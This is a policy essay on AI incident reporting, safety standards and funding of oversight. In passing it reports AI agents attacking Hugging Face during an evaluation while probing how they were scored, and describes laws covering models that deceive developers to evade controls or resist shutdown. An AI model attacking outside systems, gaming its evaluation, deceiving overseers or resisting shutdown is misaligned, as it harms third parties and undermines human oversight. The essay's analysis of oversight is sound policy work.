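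Aviation is unusually good at reporting incidents, so it could be a misleading model for AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices its designers must make. The last column of the table shows these choices for the ASRS.

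| Design choice | Options | The ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Anyone involved in aviation, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security, or people's rights | Safety |
| How far the danger developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
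| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Everyone, only the recipient, or nobody | Only NASA, which then removes it |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Alerts and a public database |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because each goal calls for a different design. A regulator that fines companies for what they report will receive fewer voluntary reports. A government that wants both may need two systems, as aviation has.

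Near misses matter for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, but any developer that learned only from disasters would have very few cases to study. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

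Mandatory reporting works best for serious harm, and the wording of the rules matters a great deal. American states require companies to tell people when hackers steal their data, but some exempted encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the hackers had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. Car manufacturers also exploited vague rules by telling the federal safety regulator that certain defects weren't related to safety. One later recalled its cars for those same defects.

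A low reporting threshold can overwhelm staff with trivial reports. Duplicate requirements can also add to their work. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Wei and Heim suggest that a company with a serious AI incident could send a short notice immediately and add details after investigating.

Research has found a fairly consistent division in who should receive reports. Regulators usually receive mandatory reports because they can act on them. Agencies without enforcement powers are better suited to running voluntary systems because those who report incidents trust them more. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about failures that make its own oversight look poor.

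But giving the job to a trusted agency isn't enough to get companies to take part. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, modelled on the one for aviation, and only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's anniversary newsletter lists the railway system among those that have followed its model, but omits the low participation.

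AI developers might behave more like the railways than the airlines. Wei and Heim point out that developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and have almost no unionised staff, whereas unions helped to run some of aviation's voluntary schemes. Immunity is also harder to offer in AI. The FAA can offer pilots valuable immunity because it controls their licences, but AI engineers don't need a licence, and their employers worry about lawsuits from victims, which a regulator can't waive. Protection from lawsuits does seem to matter to potential reporters, since 72% of doctors in one survey said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in court.

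Wei and Heim compared industries with well-established reporting systems, so their comparison describes common practice but can't show that this practice made those industries safer. They also didn't weigh the benefits of reporting AI incidents against the costs.

### Four disclosures in 2026

Companies sometimes disclose AI incidents even when there is no public system to report to. The table shows how soon they did so and why, with a dash where the date or reason is missing.

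| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Developer's publication | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face knew first, and announced the attack on 16 July | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August | The attack was already public |
| Anthropic's models and three outside organisations | During evaluations dating back to April | – | – | 30 July | – |
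| OpenAI's agents and an Australian Medicare statistics portal | – | – | – | Confirmed in September | – |
| Google | May | – | – | Confirmed in September | – |

Most dates for the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, come from OpenAI's technical report and from Fortune. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure, and SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reported OpenAI's confirmation of the Australian incident.

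OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, which is faster than most reporting laws would require. Identifying the source took longer. For a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder that nobody had identified. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that delay. A central body might have, if Hugging Face could have reported the attack to it and the body had then asked every developer to check its own systems.

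Anthropic published its account nine days after OpenAI's announcement, although some of the evaluations involved were at least three months old. The news about OpenAI may have led Anthropic to review its own tests, though the order of events alone doesn't prove it. If it did, one company's disclosure helped uncover another's problem, which is the purpose of a reporting system. Google's confirmation came about four months after the event, so the public and Google's rivals waited much longer for it than for OpenAI's.

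These cases can't show what share of incidents companies disclose, because incidents that companies keep quiet are never counted. The cases also involve some of the world's most closely watched companies. A smaller developer would face much less pressure to disclose an incident that its victim hadn't noticed.

METR, a private evaluator, independently investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its results only about six weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's full report. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Other developers can use a finding like that when they design their tests. But unlike the NTSB, METR cannot compel a developer to hand over records or let its staff be questioned. SC Media reports that AI companies still largely investigate and report their own breaches, which critics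 see as a conflict of interest.

Companies can also tell one another about incidents through information-sharing centres or inspection clubs, but outsiders usually see little of what they share.

### A database built from the news

The AI Incident Database is the best-known attempt at a public record of AI incidents. Sean McGregor, an engineer, began work on it in 2018, and a non-profit organisation now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an earlier one. The database holds more than 1,000 incidents. NASA receives several times that many aviation reports every month, though a pilot's account of one mistake isn't equivalent to an AI incident that made the news.

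The database has been useful. The Guardian drew on its analysis when it reported that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) had reached an industrial scale. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) says the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, partly based its common framework for reporting AI incidents on the project's work.

Its reliance on the press limits what engineers can learn from it. Journalists can find a fraud victim or a grieving family much more easily than a near miss inside a laboratory. An article may describe the harm in detail without explaining which version of a model was involved or which safeguard failed. The number of recorded incidents also depends partly on how interested journalists are in AI, so a rising count doesn't necessarily mean AI is becoming more dangerous. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has the same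 weakness, because it searches the web for media reports.

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. He blames lawsuits for the companies' reluctance. If a product hurts someone, the victim's lawyers would ask for any written account of how it happened. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar cases were waiting. Many companies do keep bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information but don't use the word "incident". McGregor suggests that their lawyers help turn those records into engineering requirements. That might make each company's products safer, but its rivals would learn nothing from it.

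He advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because companies and officials have shared information about software flaws for decades. Collecting reports of harm to users would be harder politically, since it could expose powerful companies to more lawsuits. But starting with security would at first leave out cases such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself, and the families who most need answers might have to wait the longest for them.

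The Federation of American Scientists wants a law guaranteeing a federal reporting hub, partly because private databases last only as long as the organisations behind them keep funding them. As with CAISI, a law would protect the hub better from closure than from underfunding.

### Who has to report what

Europe and California already have reporting duties, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. The table also includes two proposals from the US Congress.

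| Measure | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How soon | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | Usually within 15 days, and sooner for deaths | Not required |
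| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much as in California |
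| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Developers of models the Commerce Department designates | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Commerce Department | 7 days | Yes, for several kinds |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (proposed) | The bill centres on investigations, not companies' reports | Major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI | A new federal board | – | – |

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Near misses don't count. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and most of these rules now apply from December 2027.

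California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This last clause comes closest to covering near misses, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

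The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably falls outside most of California's definition. OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents' behaviour met the conditions on deception, and its lawyers could dispute that it did. OpenAI may therefore have had no clear duty under California's law to report one of the year's most widely discussed AI incidents.

The laws also don't cover most of the events developers could learn from. If five developers each had one harmful incident a year that was serious enough to report, and near misses were 300 times as common (the highest estimate Wei and Heim cite), the state would receive five reports while 1,500 near misses went unreported. Requiring companies to report all 1,500 might only lead them to keep poorer records, so a voluntary channel alongside the law is probably the better remedy.

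California lets members of the public report incidents, but it exempts individual reports from public records requests and, from 2027, will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Confidentiality may encourage candour, but it could also leave a rival developer waiting months for a warning. NASA's analysts send urgent alerts without waiting for a yearly report. McGregor thinks the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing AI incident data on a large scale doesn't yet exist.

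The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would cover much more. For example, a developer would have to report a model's attempt to resist being shut down, even if the attempt failed. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department could also pass reports to intelligence agencies and the police where appropriate. Sharing reports this way makes sense for stolen models, but it might lead developers to describe ambiguous events as cautiously as the car manufacturers did.

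A separate House bill, H.R. 9333, would have the government define terms such as "accident", "hazard" and "misuse" for AI and set criteria for a national database of AI flaws, according to an amendment from the House Science Committee (2026). This is a smaller step than a reporting mandate, but without agreed definitions, two companies could have the same failure and only one would report it.

### A safety board for AI and cyberattacks

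On 18 November 2026, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to investigate the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Like the NTSB, the board would have no power to regulate, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A majority of its members would have to approve each investigation, using published criteria, ExecutiveGov reports.

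The limit on liability is a sensible answer to the companies' fear of lawsuits, but the board's location is harder to defend. The NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising its own parent department. A board inside CISA might have to investigate an attack that CISA had failed to prevent. CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, also set a discouraging precedent in January 2025, when it dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An executive order had created that board, which had investigated major hacks since 2022. An act of Congress would give its successor firmer legal protection.

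Senator Edward Markey's rival bill, introduced in September, would make the board an independent agency. Its five members could issue subpoenas, and the board would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses in cybersecurity, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The bill would therefore combine the work of the NTSB with something like NASA's. Putting both jobs in one agency could make people hesitate to report, because the agency that receives their reports could also subpoena their employer's documents. Anonymity would reduce that risk but make it harder for investigators to ask follow-up questions.

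Both bills are mainly about cyberattacks, which fits McGregor's advice to start with security. Neither board would be an obvious place to investigate a chatbot's role in a suicide or a medical AI system that repeatedly missed the same disease.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they and their allies have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place, but her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

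## Who should write the standards

A law on incident reports needs a definition of an incident, and an auditor needs a list of things to check. Somebody has to write both, and a document that starts as advice can end up determining which products a company may sell.

A standards body usually begins by forming a committee of experts, whose employers pay for their time. The committee drafts a text, circulates it for comment and revises it until nobody maintains a serious objection, which is roughly what standards bodies mean by consensus. In Europe, two private organisations of national standards bodies, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, then hold a public enquiry and a formal vote of their members. They then publish the standard, which their members usually sell.

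Nobody has to follow a standard just because it exists. A buyer can make it a condition of a contract, and an insurer can charge more to a company that ignores it. Legislators can require it or reward those who follow it. Brundage adds that investors could check a developer's practices before lending to it. He wants several of these pressures at once, partly because a developer that isn't worried about lawsuits may still care about its insurance premiums.

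Courts also use standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but they don't have to accept an industry's view. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug companies didn't supply radios.

### Measurements and limits

A measurement standard describes how to run a test, such as how many times to attack a model's safeguards and how to count the successful attacks. A safety threshold sets the success rate above which a developer may not release the model. Experts can settle most questions about measurement by checking whether different laboratories get the same answer.

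Suppose engineers agree on a test, and one attack in 1,000 gets through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be, who would suffer it and what people would lose without the model. They can estimate these things, but their training gives them no special authority to weigh one person's risk against another's benefit.

The EU's AI Act requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but doesn't specify how much risk that is. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, points out in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that the standards bodies will therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

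Definitions can contain the same kind of judgement. In ISO's international standards, "risk" covers risk to an organisation's own aims, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert on the European committee told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

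### The engineers' boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Another shoe factory in the state had an explosion the following year, and in 1907 Massachusetts passed a law that led to detailed rules for building boilers. Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911. Manufacturers that sold across the country faced the prospect of different rules in every state.

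In the same year, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional association, appointed a committee to write uniform rules. Boiler makers objected to the early drafts, so the society held hearings and revised them. It published the finished code, known as the 1914 edition, in 1915.

The code contained measurements and limits. It described how to test the steel, and it generally required a new boiler to be strong enough to withstand five times its working pressure. The factor of five was a choice, because a higher one would have made boilers safer but more expensive. ASME later reduced it to four and then to 3.5 as materials and inspection improved.

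States and cities wrote the code into their own laws over the following decades. In 1919 their chief inspectors formed a national board so that a boiler approved in one place could be used in another. Insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s. Their inspectors did much of the checking under state commissions, and the insurers had good reason to check carefully because they would have to pay for an explosion.

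The engineers supplied expertise and a single text for the whole country, which no state legislature could have done. But the states wrote the first rules, which the committee drew on, and gave the code legal force. The threat of many conflicting state laws also gave manufacturers a reason to cooperate. Boiler explosions later became much rarer, although better steel, welding and the switch from steam to electric motors in factories also helped.

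The boiler code shows that a private body can write a good safety threshold, at least when elected legislatures decide whether to adopt it and a bad threshold would soon cause visible failures.

### Europe's late standards

Since 1985 the EU has often put only essential requirements into product laws and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a standard, reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show compliance in some other way.

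The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed. Their joint committee missed an autumn 2025 deadline and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, says the work was delayed because it was complex, an unusually large committee had to agree, and no international standard covered some requirements.

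Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a single dispute delayed work on the standards by more than a year. Large American companies wanted Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard on how an organisation manages AI. The AI Act regulates products, so a company could meet the ISO standard and still sell a system that broke the law.

In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry would skip the formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, which is one of the main reasons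 for giving the work to these bodies.

A month later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the EU did so in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as job-screening software, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

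### Did late standards cause the postponement?

The lack of standards was the Commission's main public reason for delaying the high-risk rules. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president, said that companies needed standards, specifications and guidelines before the rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Under the original proposal, the rules would have started some months after the supporting standards or other tools were ready, with dates in 2027 and 2028 as the latest possible start. Negotiators later made those dates fixed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so the rules will not start earlier even if the standards are ready sooner.

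Late standards were one of several problems. The preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also mentions delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking products. The Commission had missed a deadline for its guidance. TRT World cites media reports that large American and European technology companies lobbied for easier rules and that the US government raised concerns.

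Parts of the Omnibus had nothing to do with standards. It weakened companies' duty to teach their staff about AI, for example, and extended concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. This suggests that the EU also wanted to reduce the burden on business, although the same law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The dates help separate these causes. Standards that arrived at the end of 2026 would have missed the original August start by about five months, but the law postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months. The European Commission's review and companies' preparations would take up part of the other 11 months. The Commission could also have written its own "common specifications", as the AI Act allows. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to, though it might issue guidance.

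Because the standards were late, some postponement was hard to avoid unless the EU was willing to enforce vague requirements without them. The late standards don't explain the full length of the postponement or the decision to fix the dates. Public documents can't establish whether the Commission would have proposed a delay without the lobbying.

### A faster code and a voluntary framework

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU's AI Office instead appointed independent chairs, many of them academics, to write a code of practice. They began in September 2024, published a first draft in November and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

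| | EU high-risk standards | EU code of practice | US risk management framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convened by** | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | EU AI Office | NIST, at Congress's direction |
| **Written by** | A committee of experts appointed by national standards bodies | Independent chairs, after consulting developers and others | NIST staff, after public comments |
| **Time taken** | May 2023 to a target of late 2026 | September 2024 to July 2025 | July 2021 to January 2023 |
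| **Benefit of following it** | Presumption of conformity, once cited | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | None under federal law, but some state laws give it weight |

The code was faster partly because its chairs could hear objections and then decide on the text without a vote by national delegations. It was also easier to write, because it covers few developers and is less detailed than a set of technical standards. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that a public office would have finished the high-risk standards in ten months.

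Public organisers also worked closely with industry. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in helping to draft the EU's AI Code of Practice, but only model developers were invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs, Corporate Europe Observatory found. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports the group's later claim that large companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. The finished code asks developers to define and justify their own levels of acceptable risk for the gravest dangers, so the public office that ran the process left much of the decision about thresholds to the companies.

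In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It groups an organisation's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital using it would assign responsibility for an AI system, work out whom the system could harm, measure those risks and act on the results. The framework doesn't specify how much risk the hospital should tolerate.

Araujo and colleagues described American and Japanese work on standards in 2024 as "light-touch", unlike the EU's, which feeds into regulation. But voluntary guidance can gain legal weight later. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. California requires the largest developers to explain how they build national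 and international standards into their safety plans. NIST's staff can therefore affect companies' legal duties even though Congress never voted on the contents of NIST's guidance.

In early 2026 CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending emails or buying goods. It wants industry to lead the work and plans research on agents' security and identity. A shop, for instance, needs to know whose agent is placing an order. Companies have a reason to agree on how to check this, because agents are more useful if every shop can recognise them. They have less reason to agree on a costly limit, such as how much an agent may spend without asking its owner.

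### Who sits on the committee

Stigler expected industries to shape the rules that govern them, and they can do so through a standards committee. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts on their AI committee. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as members.

| Background | People | Share |
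|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the experts the search found. The Commission put the total at more than 200, so the search missed many. Consultants may also be keener than civil servants to advertise their role online.

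The Commission later told the Ombudsman that, in a 2025 survey of the committee's working groups, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on the standards bodies' internal platform, where the public can't check them. This differs from the campaigners' count, but both could be roughly right if the survey treated some consultants as independents. Without the 24 consultants, companies' share of the campaigners' list falls to 38%. Consultants don't have to reveal publicly which client is paying them, so outsiders can't tell which count is fairer.

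Votes are distributed less evenly than seats. National standards bodies cast the votes, and civil society made up only 4% of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

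Taking part is also expensive. Members pay fees to their national body and usually cover their own travel, but the time it takes is probably a bigger burden. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called following the work and gathering her members' views a full-time job. Another non-profit expert waited nine months for access to documents. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, a presentation at Lund University, White and Larsson (2025) urged more academics to join, but thought the opportunity costs that keep civil society away would be difficult to overcome.

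These figures show that companies have more chances to influence the standards, but not that they get what they want. They didn't in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, where the Commission ruled that the standard was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement and the committee wrote a European one. A public body with the power to refuse a standard can therefore limit capture.

Companies had more success in choosing the texts that drafters started from. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development closely resembled international ones, and that corporate employees had edited six of the seven international standards that named an editor. The delay may have suited some companies too. Several people the group interviewed suspected that it was deliberate, but they offered no proof.

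### Paying for seats and opening the texts

EU law already gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers the right to representation in standards work, and the EU funds one organisation for each. According to the Commission, average annual grants are €1.65m for small businesses, €1.37m for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for the workers' organisation, ETUC. The total, about €4.2m a year, has to cover every field of standards, not only AI.

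The funding has given the four organisations some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, and ETUC leads a group on making the process more inclusive. But none of them has a vote. Giving each of them one would do more to balance the committee than paying for a few more trips.

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow the conflict-of-interest and transparency rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That objection is good when the committee is deciding how to test a system, but much weaker when it is deciding how much risk the public should bear. Legislators or a public regulator could decide the acceptable risk instead, after hearing from the same experts.

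People also need to be able to read the standards. The European Commission had refused to give two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of standards they requested. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because cited standards form part of EU law. A parent shouldn't have to pay to find out what the law requires of a toy, and neither should a job applicant who wants to know what it requires of screening software.

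The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and committee minutes can stay confidential. It also says that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied that the Court hadn't decided whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Without those records, outsiders can't trace which company proposed a clause, so they can't properly test the capture argument.

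National standards bodies sell the standards they publish, so they could lose income if people can read the cited ones for free.

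## Who should pay

Taxpayers, developers or donors can pay for free standards, government testers and the staff who study incident reports.

New York is using both taxes and donations to pay for AI safety work. Its state budget sets aside $10.4m to carry out the RAISE Act, its AI safety law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also launched a university centre to evaluate advanced AI systems, with $55m in donations and capital. Donations can get a centre started quickly, but donors may lose interest, and some may own shares in the companies it evaluates.

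### Taxpayers or developers

The argument for general taxation is that safer AI benefits everyone, so everyone should contribute. Gekker and colleagues want public investment in security measures that no single company can justify commercially. A taxpayer-funded tester also has no client to please, an argument that Mint's *AI oversight* makes for Britain's AISI.

Others think the people who create a risk should pay to control it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing activities that harm outsiders, so that producers would take the harm into account. In 1972 the OECD adopted the "polluter pays" principle, under which a polluter bears the cost of the control measures that public authorities require. The fact that people downstream benefit from a factory's filter doesn't by itself mean they should pay for it.

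On this view, free public testing is a subsidy to some of the world's richest companies. AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI then fixed. British taxpayers paid for the testers' time, whereas a commercial security firm would have charged OpenAI. Free testing also means that a company deciding whether to build a risky model doesn't bear its full cost, which may lead it to build more of them. Taxpayers who never use a chatbot help pay for the tests, while the developer's shareholders keep the profits. If the developer paid, it would probably pass some of the cost on to its customers, who at least chose to use the product.

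This is a good argument for charging a developer for tests of its own models. It is weaker for research into new test methods, which future developers and other countries can also use. The US government also can't use it to decide who should pay when CAISI evaluates a Chinese model. A Chinese developer that gives its model away is unlikely to pay a bill from the US government, and charging OpenAI would make one company pay for a risk that its rival created.

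The main objection to charging developers is that they may gain influence over the people they pay. The Gujarat factories had this influence because they could choose another auditor. A developer can't withhold a compulsory levy, but an industry that supplies most of an agency's budget can still bargain over what it gets in return. Tax funding carries a similar risk because it makes an agency depend on politicians. CAISI was publicly funded when the White House removed its head.

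### Four public bodies and their money

Governments have long charged other industries for oversight, and the details of those charges affect how much influence the industries gain.

| Body | Money | Who sets the amount | Does payment depend on a decision in the payer's favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | About $819m in fees, from a 2026 budget of $971.5m | The NRC, by an annual rule under a law that requires it to recover most of its costs | Not for reviews and inspections; annual fees fall on licence holders |
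| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug reviews | About $1.5bn in fees for 2027, before adjustments | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with industry; the FDA then calculates each year's rates | Not for applications; a separate fee falls on approved products |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | About £780m in 2025–26, from fees | The FCA, after consulting firms | Not for applications; annual fees fall on authorised firms |
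| US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | About $140m a year, from taxes | Congress | No fee |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers about 84% of its budget from the companies it regulates. It expects to collect $188.2m from charges for particular services, such as reviewing an application, and $630.6m from annual fees, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The standard charge for a reviewer's time is $337 an hour, which gives applicants a reason to submit clear and complete paperwork. An operating reactor also pays an annual fee of $5,554,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

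Taxpayers cover most of the remaining $152.6m. This includes $13.7m for exempting non-profit educational institutions, $10.4m for discounts to small companies and $19.4m for overheads that the NRC can't charge to developers of advanced reactors. An AI levy could make similar exceptions for universities and start-ups.

A drug company pays the FDA $4,600,753 in 2027 for an application that includes clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The company owes this whether or not the FDA approves the drug. It also pays a yearly fee of $416,857 for each approved product that the law covers.

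Both agencies set their annual fees on approved products and licensed reactors to raise a target sum, so one more approval mostly spreads the same total over more payers. The fees therefore give a regulator little short-term incentive to approve more. The incentive is stronger over the long run, because a growing industry can support a larger regulator.

The FCA, which regulates British financial firms, receives no money from general taxation. It sorts firms by the kind of business they do and generally charges bigger firms more. It can use fines to cover its enforcement costs but must pass the rest to the Treasury, so it can't increase its budget by fining more firms.

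The NTSB doesn't charge the airlines or manufacturers whose accidents it investigates. A fee for each investigation would raise little money in a safe year, but the board would still need to keep its experts. A levy on all airlines could solve that problem, but the airlines might then expect a say in which accidents the board investigated.

### What drug companies received for their fees

By the early 1990s, drug companies and patients' groups were complaining that the FDA took too long to review new medicines. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it decided on applications. The target was eventually 12 months for most standard applications and six for priority ones, and a later agreement cut the standard target to ten months.

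The median time to approve a new drug fell from about two years in the early 1990s to about one year by the end of the decade. Some of this might have happened without the fees, because the FDA was already under pressure to speed up. In a 2003 study in *Health Affairs*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals were faster when the FDA had more staff, whether fees or taxes paid for them. If so, Congress could have achieved much of the extra speed by paying for more staff with public money.

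In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn then asked whether the deadlines had affected safety. They found that approvals had bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, looking at what happened after the drugs went on sale.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
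|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have serious problems, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large. Also, nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so drugs that were hard to assess might have both taken longer to review and carried more hidden risks.

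FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the link wasn't statistically significant after correction. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues used richer data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. They suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but the later study makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to errors in the first.

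The deadlines may have caused some bad approvals, but they also got good drugs to patients sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years. Faster review of AI models might not bring the same benefits, since most new models aren't used to treat fatal diseases.

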